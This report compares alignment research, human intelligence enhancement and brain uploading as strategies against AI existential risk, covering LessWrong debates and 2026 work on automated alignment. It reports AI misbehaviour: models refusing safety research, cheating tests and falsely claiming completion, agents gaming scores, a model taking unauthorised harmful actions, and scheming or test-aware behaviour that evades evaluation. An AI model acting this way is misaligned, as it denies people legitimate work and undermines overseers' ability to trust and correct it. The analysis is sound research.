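# Alignment research, human enhancement or uploading: choosing how to reduce existential risk from AI under uncertainty

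## Three ways to reduce AI risk and how the choice between them arose

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI will wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. People who want to reduce this risk have disagreed since about 2008 over where to put their effort. Some favour research on making AI systems safe. Others would rather develop technologies that raise human intelligence, or that copy human brains into software, and leave the hardest work on AI to the resulting people or copies. Nobody can compare these strategies by experiment, so all sides have had to argue from theory, forecasts and analogies with other technologies.

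In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one that could cause the extinction of intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Even a terrible conventional world war would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover from it.

### Why superintelligence might be dangerous by default

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do. A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay for general readers, Bostrom (2009) pointed out that humans dominate Earth because of their brains, not strong muscles or sharp teeth. On that reasoning, a machine sufficiently more intelligent than humans could come to dominate instead.

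The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 how a machine might get such a lead. He thought machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, and would then find further improvements. He called this process an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, considered how fast it would be. Better AI speeds up AI research, but the easiest improvements come first and later ones are harder. They still expected a fast explosion, for two reasons. If software is the bottleneck, there may be enough hardware to run many fast copies of the crucial program by the time someone writes it. Humans are also the first species able to build a technological civilisation, so they may be about the least intelligent species that could, which would leave a lot of room for greater intelligence. Neither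 reason gives a figure for the rate, which they conceded was hard to estimate.

A fast intelligence explosion would be harmless if the resulting machine had the right goals. A goal here is whatever outcome the machine's behaviour steers towards. Yudkowsky and colleagues worried that a superintelligence would be indifferent to people, not that it would resent them like the robots in science fiction. People need energy and materials to survive, and a superintelligence could use the same resources for almost any goal. In an example from Bostrom's 2002 paper, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked.

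In *So You Want to Save the World*, Luke Muehlhauser (2011) quoted the researcher Daniel Dewey's argument that human values are complex and fragile, so an AI's goals will overlap very little with them unless its makers spend significant resources engineering the overlap. Disaster is the "default" in the sense that a team can cause it simply by getting the AI to work before getting its goals right. Testing might not expose the mistake, because an AI with unsafe goals could imitate a safe one until it was too powerful for anyone to switch off.

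A reader can doubt any step of this argument. Self-improvement might be slow enough for people to correct mistakes as they go, or AI systems might not pursue goals as single-mindedly as the argument requires. Most participants in the debate over priorities accept a substantial chance that every step is true, and they disagree about what to do in that case.

### Why the order of technologies matters

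Bostrom doubted that anyone could stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential. Bans get violated, and with some technologies a single violation is enough to cause a catastrophe. But people can influence how fast different technologies develop, and sometimes which comes first. Bostrom therefore proposed speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones so that the protective ones arrive first, an approach this debate now calls differential development. It is easy to tell that vaccines are protective and biological weapons are dangerous.

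The order of development matters so much because trial and error doesn't work for superintelligence. Engineers normally build something, watch it break and build a better version. But a civilisation that loses control of a superintelligence may not get a second attempt, so the means of making superintelligence safe must exist before it is built.

In a 2002 paper, Bostrom thought that superintelligence should come early, and in particular before advanced nanotechnology, because superintelligence could help people defend themselves against nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main possible exception was that if it is important to reach superintelligence by uploading human minds, there is a case for developing nanotechnology first, because it would make uploading much easier. Bostrom also saw a strong initial case for pursuing human "intelligence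 augmentation" as vigorously as possible. All three programmes that people later compared already appear in the paper, though Bostrom did not compare them with one another.

### The three routes

In this report, a *route* is one of those three programmes. Each rests on a *theory of change*, an account of the steps by which it is supposed to lower the risk.

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue what their makers or humanity intend. Its theory of change is the most direct of the three. Researchers find out how to give an AI good goals that stay fixed as it grows more capable, and developers use the method in the first systems powerful enough to be dangerous. Until about 2014, the target was commonly called Friendly AI, a superintelligence whose goals are reliably good for humanity. Yudkowsky and colleagues compared such an AI to Gandhi, who does not want to kill people and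 would therefore refuse a pill that made him want to. Similarly, an AI that starts out with good goals should avoid rewriting itself to have bad ones. The problem is how to give it good goals at the start. No one can write out a complete list, so the AI might instead learn them from people.

Intelligence enhancement means raising human intelligence by biological or technical means, such as embryo selection, drugs or brain surgery. Older texts call it intelligence amplification, or IA. Supporters expect that smarter people would have a better chance of solving the alignment problem and would see more clearly why nobody should build superintelligence until it is solved. Most versions of the plan require the rest of the world to hold off on building superintelligence until those people are ready.

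Whole-brain emulation, or uploading, means scanning a brain and running a working model of it on a computer. The running model is an upload. An upload of a trustworthy person would, if the copy is faithful, have that person's motives, so its makers would not have to specify human values from scratch. It could also run faster than a biological brain, and a team of uploaded researchers might get through years of safety work in a much shorter time. Yudkowsky and colleagues included "stable brain emulations" among the research programmes they hoped to start, which is worth noticing because the Singularity Institute, the organisation that published their paper, had made Friendly AI its primary approach. (It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.)

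The three routes overlap because, on most accounts, enhanced people and uploads would still have to solve alignment eventually. A supporter of enhancement can fully accept the case for alignment research and still think that today's researchers are the wrong people to finish it.

### How the choice took shape, 2009–2013

Much of the early argument took place on LessWrong, a discussion site that started in 2009 and drew many people interested in AI risk. Two posts that year argued that cognitive enhancement would lower existential risk because smarter people believe fewer falsehoods and choose better governments. The supporting evidence was a study that found higher rates of atheism in countries with higher average IQ, another that linked education and intelligence to democracy and the rule of law, and a psychological study in which more intelligent people avoided some cognitive biases, though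 far from all.

Readers objected that comparisons between countries may mostly reflect differences in wealth, and that good government may raise test scores rather than result from them. These objections are sound, and they leave the national correlations with almost no value as evidence about enhancement. Another reader argued that if the most worrying accidents in AI or biotechnology would come from fairly intelligent, well-meaning people, then having more such people would make the world more dangerous. Better data on intelligence and false belief would not answer that objection.

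In 2011 Wei Dai, a computer scientist who often wrote on LessWrong, turned the discussion into a question about strategy by asking "In what direction should we nudge the future" to make a good outcome from superintelligence as likely as possible. "We" meant the small community around LessWrong, the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford. Wei Dai chose this wording because asking what quest would save the world seemed likely to appeal more to people's wish to impress others than to their ability to plan, while asking which strategy maximises expected utility seemed too technical for a problem that nobody had the formal tools to solve. "Nudge" was also accurate, because a few dozen people with modest funds could not decide which technologies the world would develop, but they might shift the odds a little.

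Wei Dai assumed that humanity would eventually want a Friendly superintelligence, since otherwise an unfriendly one would probably arise or civilisation would collapse. The question was then whether to build one from scratch or improve human minds first. Wei Dai leaned towards improving minds first, partly on the suspicion that building a safe AI takes more intelligence than building a dangerous one. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute took the other side, having argued in 2008 that waiting for enhanced humans could be fatal if AI turned out to be easier than enhancement.

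It then emerged that Justin Shovelain, another member of the community, had independently written and circulated a draft arguing for "IA first". Most of the roughly two dozen people he showed it to agreed or nearly agreed. This is weak evidence of wider opinion, because Shovelain picked the readers and they had just read one side of the case. Still, it suggests that the enhancement-first view had more private support in this circle than an outsider would expect from the Singularity Institute's programme. Wei Dai was surprised that so few people had defended "AI first".

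Muehlhauser, by then head of the Singularity Institute, took up the question. The December 2011 post quoted earlier had already described the community's priorities as unclear and raised the question of whether to accelerate uploading so that uploads could solve the problems of Friendly AI. The introduction to a series, *AI Risk and Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), appeared in March 2012. It quoted Wei Dai's question, set out to answer it, and listed more than twenty others, including how hard Friendly AI is to create, whether there is a safe way to do uploads, and how difficult it would be to stabilise the world so that people could work on Friendly AI slowly. Instalments on the history of the field followed within weeks, and an April instalment laid out the possibilities as a probability tree. The series then stalled because Muehlhauser had other priorities and each further step depended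 on basic material that no one had yet written up clearly. A post on intelligence amplification and Friendly AI followed in September 2013.

Even close colleagues disagreed widely in their replies to the introduction. A researcher associated with the Future of Humanity Institute recommended pushing for whole-brain emulation because no one was likely to finish Friendly AI in time. This researcher thought the other methods were less likely to turn out safe but more likely to be completed. Another participant was baffled that a method with a lower chance of working could be the better bet. The two were using "working" in different senses. A method's chance of success is the chance that people complete it in time, multiplied by the chance that it turns out well once complete. To use invented numbers, a method with a 2 per cent chance of completion and a 90 per cent chance of a good result once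 complete has a 1.8 per cent chance of success. One with a 20 per cent chance of completion and a 30 per cent chance of a good result has a 6 per cent chance. Much of the later disagreement is about which of the two factors deserves more attention.

The same researcher recalled that colleagues at the institute had put odds of 20 to 80 per cent on each step in the argument for AI catastrophe, which multiplied to between 10 and 20 per cent overall. The Singularity Institute's staff were more worried.

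### Meta-work, strategy work and direct work

*How can I reduce existential risk from AI?* (Muehlhauser, November 2012) sorts what a concerned person could do into three kinds of work. Meta-work builds resources that will be useful whatever the right plan turns out to be, such as money, skills and a community. Strategy work improves understanding of the problem, for instance by modelling the effects of different interventions. Direct work tackles the problem itself through technical research, political action or the development of particular technologies. Alignment research, enhancement and uploading are all direct work, while Wei Dai's question was a call for strategy work.

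Muehlhauser admitted that the lines between meta-work, strategy and direct work were fuzzy. A campaign to raise awareness might be meta-work if it aims to bring in funds, and direct work if it aims to change policy. Muehlhauser also warned that people who do only meta-work for a while tend never to move on to anything else, and so advised them to give at least a small sum, say $15 a month, to strategy or direct work.

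The scheme implied that strategy work would first find the promising interventions and direct work would follow. In 2012 the field was still near the start of this process. Muehlhauser reported that most researchers felt "pretty uncertain" about which interventions would help most, so they concentrated on strategy. Muehlhauser also listed nine kinds of direct work that people had proposed, and added "Or not?" to four of them: regulating AGI, accelerating AGI, banning AGI and further hardware development, and accelerating whole-brain emulation. Informed people disagreed about whether these four would lower or raise the risk. Some also wondered whether humans could solve the problem of safe AGI without cognitive enhancement, while others feared that enhancement would only hasten dangerous technologies.

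The argument for doing strategy work first rests on the *value of information*, which is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if people learn something before they make it. That value can be high when a wrong choice does actual harm. But one commenter expected many of the strategic insights to come from the technical work, because only people who try to solve the mathematics of Friendly AI will find out how hard it is. Another doubted that this would help much in comparing the options, since people can learn little about the dangers of other approaches to AGI by studying the mathematics of one.

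### Why the question returned

The question came back more urgently after 2023. AI systems were improving fast, which made AGI look closer than it had in 2012. More people in the field doubted that alignment research would succeed in time, and new money gave funders a practical reason to consider what else to support. The blogger tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, had always assumed that more human brainpower is good. After starting to work on human intelligence amplification, tsvibt heard from several people who wondered whether it would increase existential risk by producing more smart people who would go on to build misaligned AI. A LessWrong reader had raised nearly the same objection in 2009.

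The choice between the routes depends mainly on three things. The first is how soon each route could be ready, which depends on its *lead time*, the time between starting to fund it and getting its benefit. The second is whether governments or companies could delay AI for long enough, perhaps through a *moratorium*, an enforced halt to the development of more capable AI. The third is *spillover*, a route's unintended contribution to dangerous AI. Alignment results could also make AI more capable, enhanced people could join AI companies, and AI developers could borrow from brain research.

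## The case for funding alignment research

Yudkowsky (2008) made the best-known argument for prioritizing alignment research in his book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. Early in his career he had considered working on human enhancement, but he chose AI mainly because he did not expect anyone to create people with greater-than-human intelligence in time to affect how AI developed. In the chapter he discussed whether enhancement could come before AI, and then whether it should, because people easily get attached to attractive options that they do not really have.

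### Building a 747 or inflating a bird

Yudkowsky started from a deliberately extreme case in which scientists upload a human brain and slowly upgrade it to superintelligence before anyone builds a general AI. They would need a computer much more powerful than the brain, because a faithful emulation has to reproduce every accident of biology that affects how the brain processes information. They would probably need advanced nanotechnology to scan the brain, and the same technology could build a desktop computer with more processing power than all living human brains combined. Researchers would also have had detailed pictures of neural circuits for years before the scans were good enough to run, and would need to understand the brain even better to upgrade one without driving the person insane. Anyone with that much computing power and knowledge could build an AI more easily, and someone probably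 would have done so by then.

He compared the two projects to building a 747 and enlarging a bird to the same size. Although a bird already flies, nobody can enlarge one that much without learning aerodynamics, and a person who has learned aerodynamics will find the aeroplane easier to build.

The analogy is a weaker argument against modest enhancement. Embryo selection, for example, uses existing differences between people and requires little understanding of how the brain works. Yudkowsky argued separately that raising an average person to an IQ of 140 adds nothing to the highest intelligence available, because smarter people already exist, and that the same money might do more if spent finding one of them and putting them to work on the problem. This overlooks that thousands of additional people at the level of today's best researchers could make a large difference even if none of them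 surpassed the best.

Enhancement could also be dangerous. Small changes in brain chemistry can trigger schizophrenia, and the risk of insanity grows as a mind moves further from the range that evolution adapted it to. A malicious person much smarter than everyone else might build a self-improving AI. Yudkowsky granted that a kind human starts out with all the moral complexity that an AI's makers would have to supply, but argued that an AI could be designed to keep its goals stable as it improves, with large margins of safety. That comparison is weaker now because developers train AI systems on huge amounts of data instead of designing them part by part, and they do not know how to build in such margins.

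Yudkowsky's practical conclusion holds even if enhancement is possible. Suppose people who worry about AI leave alignment alone and wait for enhanced humans to do it better. The wait does no harm if AI is much harder to create than enhanced humans, but it could be fatal if AI is easier, because someone will build it while nobody knows how to make it safe. Yudkowsky thought that deliberately not working on Friendly AI could help only in "a relatively small region of possibility", and would be irrelevant or harmful in a large one. He also expected enhancement to be slow, because regulators might refuse to allow experiments on humans and even geniuses take years to learn their field.

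A small group can act on this conclusion without persuading the rest of the world. Yudkowsky pointed out that raising a hundred million dollars is difficult but vastly easier than achieving global political change. A group with money can speed up a useful technology by itself, while slowing a dangerous one requires broad agreement and stopping it usually requires everyone to agree. Funders can speed up enhancement too, but most plans for using enhanced people also require the world to hold off on AI. Alignment research can at least begin without that.

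Yudkowsky was not very confident in these views. He thought some way of enhancing people might be easier and safer than AI and powerful enough to matter, in which case he might switch jobs. By 2023 his hopes had moved to enhancement.

### Wei Dai's reply

In 2011 Wei Dai described a case in which alignment research does harm, although Yudkowsky's argument makes it look harmless at worst. In Dai's case, dangerous AI and enhancement are about equally hard to develop, and safe AI is much harder than either. Work on safe AI then takes money and talent away from enhancement, which might otherwise have arrived in time. That work may also help others build dangerous AI.

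Suppose, for illustration, that dangerous AI is 30 years away, enhancement 32 years and safe AI 80 years, and that a group can shorten one of the last two by five years. Working on enhancement would bring it to 27 years, ahead of dangerous AI. Working on safe AI wouldn't help, because it would still be 75 years away and dangerous AI would come first.

Dai had reason to think this case likely, because safe superintelligence has to meet every requirement of dangerous superintelligence and some extra ones, so it can't be easier to build. Enhancement has no logical connection to AI and could turn out to be easier or harder, so Dai gave it a better chance than safe superintelligence of arriving first. Another reason was Dai's suspicion that safe AI takes more intelligence to build than dangerous AI, since it would be a surprising coincidence if both took the same amount.

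One reader answered that dangerous AI is probably much easier to create than the level of enhancement Dai hoped for, in which case waiting would be fatal. Another doubted that there was a fixed threshold of intelligence, because knowledge accumulates, and people with much the same brains have built both windmills and space shuttles. Dai replied that time was limited, probably to about a century, and that a lack of intelligence could still be decisive in that time.

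The first half of Dai's condition, that AI and human enhancement are about equally hard, looks less plausible than it did in 2011, because AI has advanced much faster. Extra money for enhancement could now make it arrive first only if somebody also slowed AI down. The second half, that safe AI is much harder than dangerous AI, is as plausible as ever. If Yudkowsky was right that AI would come first and Dai was right about the difficulty of safe AI, both alignment research and enhancement could be too slow.

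Neither argument is enough to determine how a funder should divide a budget. Yudkowsky was writing when hardly anyone worked on alignment. His reasoning shows that somebody should work on it, but not that the next million dollars will do more good there than elsewhere once the field is large.

### What has changed since 2008

Alignment research has become more urgent because, on the shorter forecasts, AI capable of causing a catastrophe could arrive within a few years, when a child born from an embryo selected today would still be very young. It is also the only one of the three routes that acts directly on the systems companies are building. Developers can apply a better training method or test to their next model, whereas an enhanced person or an upload would reduce the risk only through the work they went on to do.

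The newest reason to fund alignment research is that AI can do part of it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says that automating alignment research matters more as AI begins to build itself, because safety research has to keep pace. If automation works, the supply of researchers would grow as AI becomes more capable and the need for them increases. It would also weaken the argument for waiting for smarter humans, since the extra intelligence would come from AI.

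*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how the plan is supposed to work. The paper comes from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. First, people satisfy themselves that an existing system, Agent 0, is not *scheming*, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Many copies of Agent 0 then help human researchers work out how to align a somewhat more capable system, Agent 1. Their work ends in a safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming, given all the evidence. If the estimate is high enough, the developer puts Agent 1 to work, partly on assessing Agent 2, and the process repeats until it reaches superintelligence. The hope is that each system will be only a little more capable than the one before, so that aligning it is always feasible.

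The division of labour would change over time. At first the agents would write code, run experiments and look for bad behaviour, while people would choose the questions and decide what the results mean. Later the agents would propose new lines of research and write most of the safety assessments. People would then do roughly what a funding body does when it reads reports from the scientists it supports.

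### Trusting the assistant

This plan sounds circular. People want AI's help because they don't know how to make AI safe, but they can rely on that help only if the AI is already safe. Starting with a system weak enough for people to check avoids this problem at the first step, but each later step depends on the ones before it. If there were 20 steps and each assessment independently had a 98 per cent chance of being right, the chance of all 20 being right would be about 67 per cent (0.98²⁰).

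An AI assistant could deliberately sabotage the research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four leading models in the role of coding assistants at an AI laboratory and found no confirmed case of sabotage. Two of the models, both versions of Claude from 2025, often refused to engage with safety research. Such refusals make the models less useful, but they are easy to notice.

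Bowkis and colleagues were more concerned about honest mistakes. They distinguished crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear test of success and on which experts may disagree. Alignment research has many fuzzy tasks because nobody can measure its real target directly. Researchers can't put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm and see what happens. They have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much the results reveal about the powerful system. People are often bad at such judgements. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted that light travels through a medium called the aether, despite a lack of evidence for it.

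Physics recovered from that mistake because later experiments exposed it, but in alignment the catastrophe itself could be what exposes the mistake. Research on making AI more capable has less of this problem, since a failed idea gets a poor score and the developer can try another. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* concludes that if this difference persists, automated alignment could fail even if the alignment problem is solvable.

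Human researchers make mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expected mistakes by AI agents doing research to be harder to catch. If people train the agents by rewarding research that looks right, the remaining errors will tend to be ones reviewers miss. The agents may also make strange errors no human would think to look for, or rely on arguments no human can follow. Current models already give some cause for concern. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29 per cent of samples.

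Even correct results can add up to a wrong assessment. Three tests that each miss a scheming model one time in ten will all miss it one time in a thousand if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they share the same blind spot. Copies of the same agent have the same training, so the evidence they produce is likely to share blind spots, which would be hard to find among so much evidence.

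Supporters of the plan can reply that much of alignment research looks like ordinary experimental science, which people have a fairly good record of judging. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to make AI good at science. These are fair points about experiments, but they are less reassuring about the judgement that nothing important is missing. In a LessWrong discussion of the plan, one participant observed that a person can usually check a gap that an AI reviewer points out in a paper, but can't easily confirm that there are no gaps when the reviewer finds none.

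Bowkis and colleagues saw two possible remedies. Developers could train agents on tasks that people can check and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks they can't check, or they could break hard judgements into smaller pieces that people can supervise. Neither is ready, and the institute's researchers thought the field had made minimal progress on such tasks despite considerable effort.

### Experiments with AI alignment researchers

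In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on a small version of the first remedy. Humans may one day have to train AI systems that know more than they do. In the experiment, a weak language model stood in for the humans and a stronger one for the superhuman AI. The weak model labelled training examples, for instance by judging which of two chatbot replies was better, and the strong model learned from the labels, including the wrong ones. The agents tried to get the strong model as close as possible to the performance it would reach with correct labels.

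Their score was the share of the gap recovered. In an invented example, the weak model is right 60 per cent of the time and the strong model would reach 80 per cent with correct labels. If the strong model reaches 75 per cent after learning from the weak one, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points and scores 0.75. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000 in total.

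The agents proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared findings on a forum. They did better when the researchers gave each a different direction, since otherwise they soon converged on a few ideas. People therefore still play some part in this kind of research, though the directions the researchers gave were vague.

The comparison with humans favours the agents because the two authors were tuning published methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them keep whatever happened to do well on the test. Their best idea carried over to mathematics and coding problems, but another successful idea failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4.0 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They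 suspected they had applied it poorly, because they had tried only one simple way of reading the model's preferences.

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the mathematics questions, for example, they discovered that the most common answer was often correct. None of the researchers had predicted these shortcuts. This happened in a narrow task with a numerical score and people watching closely, so it is a bad sign for tasks that lack those advantages.

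In a broader experiment in August 2026, described in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours devising ways to retrain a small model. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on a single chip. A method scored zero overall if it failed to improve on even one of several tests, which made it harder to do well by exploiting a single test.

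The top method for each of the ten behaviours also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers compared the agents with 28 people who had each worked in AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the behaviours. These people had up to eight hours to propose a method. They submitted ideas for seven of the behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results.

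Chen and colleagues did not treat the comparison between people and agents as a direct contest, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The agents' methods also reduced capability a little. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten behaviours, by around 10 points for five of them. The methods still passed the check for lost capability because its samples were too small to rule out chance. A monitoring system flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, most of them for repeating runs in the hope of a lucky score. None of the 39 became a reported result.

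The part of the study most relevant to the chain of successors is a smaller trial in which Claude Sonnet 5 was asked to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions and brought the model's score on an automated behaviour audit to 65 per cent. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72 per cent. The winning solution used only about 2,400 training examples.

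So an AI has already done a useful part of a more capable AI's alignment training. But the agent was optimising its score on the same kind of audit that measured its success, and good behaviour in an audit is only a proxy for good behaviour in use. The study's other, more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, describes its findings better. Such agents can work only on failures that somebody has already written a test for, and the failures that matter most in a more capable model may be new.

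### Mathematical proofs and open-ended research

Mathematics shows how far AI can take research when results are easy to check. Mathematicians tried for more than three centuries to prove Fermat's Last Theorem before Andrew Wiles completed a proof in the 1990s. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models took 30 hours to put the proof into a formal language that lets a computer check every step. It also reports that they solved two open problems in black hole physics.

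People had already found the proof of Fermat's theorem, so the formal version is no evidence that AI can discover such proofs. But formal checking might avoid the circularity problem, at least for part of the work. Once a computer has checked a proof, it does not matter whether the AI that wrote it was trustworthy, as long as people have confirmed that the formal statement is the one they wanted. If researchers could express part of the alignment problem as a theorem, they could use an AI they did not trust to prove it.

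No one has stated alignment as a theorem. Mathematicians knew for centuries exactly what a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would have to show, but researchers don't agree in the same way on what it would mean to prove that an AI system has good goals. Deciding whether a given theorem is useful for understanding a real system is also a fuzzy task.

Progress on such tasks has been slower. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they first tested whether leading AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. These results are early, and Kapoor and his colleagues plan to repeat the tests with better models. They also regard alignment as only one part of a broad set of defences, and would give more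 attention to making society resilient.

Other assessments from the same autumn are consistent with this. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on verifiable tasks but probably unable to fully automate AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on its capabilities and safety, described the model as far from able to replace the company's research staff.

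AI is likely to help alignment research very unevenly. It will speed up the testing and repair of known failures long before anyone can rely on it to decide which failures to look for. A funder who accepts this has a reason to pay people to make those judgements, and to pay for better tests that AI researchers can work against.

### How well aligned current models are

The plan to use AI systems as researchers also depends on how today's models behave, and the record from 2026 is mixed. After testing Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic rated its behaviour as better aligned than that of other developers' models. But the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and analysis of its internal workings indicated that it was aware of transgressing at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined an outside test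 in which the same model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. When Anthropic released the next version, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after such incidents.

Test results are also becoming harder to interpret, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is more likely than Anthropic's other recent models to treat its situation as a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cited a measurement based on the model's internal workings. Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test, and to let that affect what it did, in 43 per cent of the transcripts from a behaviour audit, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. cheema criticised Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how this awareness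 changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

An invented example shows how much depends on the missing estimate. Suppose an older model, which never suspects a test, acts unsafely in 40 per cent of test scenarios, and a newer one in only 3 per cent. Assume the worst case, in which the newer model acts unsafely only when it does not treat a scenario as a test. If it treats 43 per cent of the scenarios as tests, its rate of unsafe behaviour in the rest is 3 divided by 0.57, or about 5.3 per cent, still far below 40 per cent. If it treats 90 per cent as tests, the rate in the rest is 30 per cent, and most of the improvement disappears. The chain of AI researchers begins with people confirming that one existing model is not scheming, and they would have to rely largely on tests that the model may recognise.

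## The case for making people more intelligent

However much AI helps with alignment research, people will at some point have to decide whether to trust the results. Supporters of intelligence enhancement want to make people better at such decisions. The blogger tsvibt, whose real name is Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, has set out the case in favour at length. A sequel that looks for the dangers, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, describes strong enhancement as a gain of 30 or 50 IQ points, which would turn an average person into a genius, or a genius into one of the best in the world. (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification.)

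IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If scores follow a bell curve all the way up, about one person in 44 scores above 130, one in 32,000 above 160 and one in 77 billion above 200. On that scale, probably nobody alive has an IQ of 200.

### Two thresholds

In 2011 Wei Dai argued for improving minds first from three premises:

1. There is a minimum level of intelligence below which people have almost no chance of building a safe superintelligence.
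2. Humanity seems at best barely intelligent enough to build an unsafe one.
3. A safe superintelligence probably takes more intelligence to build than an unsafe one.

Dai concluded that humanity would probably fail to build a safe superintelligence at its present level of intelligence, even with unlimited money.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. Suppose that building an unsafe superintelligence takes people with an IQ of 140, and that the best people available have 160. If a safe one takes 180, they will fail. If it takes 150, they can succeed, even though the thresholds differ. Dai's conclusion holds only if the gap between the thresholds is larger than the margin by which humanity already clears the lower one, so his argument depends heavily on the word "barely" in the second premise.

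The reader who doubted that there was a fixed threshold thought time could make up for intelligence, because less able people can still learn and do science, but more slowly. Even a species only just clever enough to invent windmills would eventually get to space, provided it developed scientific institutions and its civilisation survived. Dai thought such a species might get stuck, because trial and error and a feel for mechanics are enough to build a windmill, but a space shuttle needs higher mathematics, which some people can't learn.

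Another reader pointed to the theories of probability, utility and causality, all developed in the past 500 years, and argued that even one fundamental advance per century would take humanity well past "barely" in another 500. This reader found the premise much more plausible once Dai limited it to the next century, by the end of which enhancement or uploading would probably have arrived anyway. The premise is then about what people can do before a deadline, and a group that needs 200 years to solve a problem but has only 30 is in practice unable to solve it.

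The argument also holds without a sharp minimum. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* compared humans to a programming language in which every program is possible but few are easy to write. For a species like that, raising average IQ by 20 or 30 points might make a significant difference in solving problems such as alignment.

The second premise has held up less well. One of the 2011 readers observed that people seem barely smart enough to do many things when those things first become possible. The Wright brothers barely got off the ground in 1903, and people with no more natural ability landed on the Moon 66 years later. AI has also advanced greatly since 2011 without any increase in human intelligence, which suggests that humanity clears the lower threshold by more than Dai thought. Another reader expected that people would build advanced machines with the help of slightly less advanced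 ones. To the extent that this is now happening, human intelligence matters less for building AI. It would also matter less for making AI safe if people could trust machines to help with the safety work.

On the third premise, a sceptic asked for evidence that people as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann would find the step from unsafe to safe AI much smaller than other very intelligent people do. The sceptic's standard was that AGI built by von Neumanns should be at least twice as likely to be safe. Dai had no such evidence, and Dai's reply makes knowing when to stop the main benefit of intelligence. If even von Neumanns could not try to build safe AI without unacceptable risk, Dai argued, they would probably realise it and look for a less direct approach, such as creating still smarter people.

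### Why a little more intelligence might be worse

Dai also suggested that the risk of accidentally building an unsafe superintelligence first rises and then falls as the builders' intelligence increases. People of low ability can't build a superintelligence, and very able people can build a safe one. The risk is greatest among people in between, who can build one but can't control it.

This is a problem for Dai's argument. If humanity is barely able to build an unsafe superintelligence, it is still on the rising side of the curve, where a small increase in intelligence makes an accident more likely. Enhancement would reduce the risk only if it took the builders past the peak, to a point where the risk is lower than where they started. The threshold argument therefore supports large gains in intelligence better than small ones.

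A reader in an earlier LessWrong discussion made a related point about whole populations. If preventing a disaster takes more intelligence than causing one, raising everybody's intelligence enlarges both the group able to cause it and the group able to prevent it, but by different factors. For example, if the levels required are IQs of 130 and 160, and average IQ rises by 15 points, the number of people above 130 in every million rises from about 23,000 to 159,000, a factor of seven. The number above 160 rises from about 32 to 1,350, a factor of more than 40.

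There were about 700 people able to cause the disaster for each one able to prevent it, and now there are fewer than 120, but there are also 136,000 more people able to cause it. The change helps a great deal if safety depends on the best researchers finding a solution that everyone else then adopts, but it could do harm if a single careless team is enough to cause the disaster.

### Muehlhauser's doubts

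In his 2013 post, Muehlhauser discussed five considerations about enhancement. One was its effect on economic growth, which he thought especially important. Another was a stronger form of Dai's worry, that perhaps only a large team with IQs above 200 could build Friendly AI, while people with IQs of 130 to 170 could build unfriendly AI with a few more decades, a lot of computing power, and trial and error.

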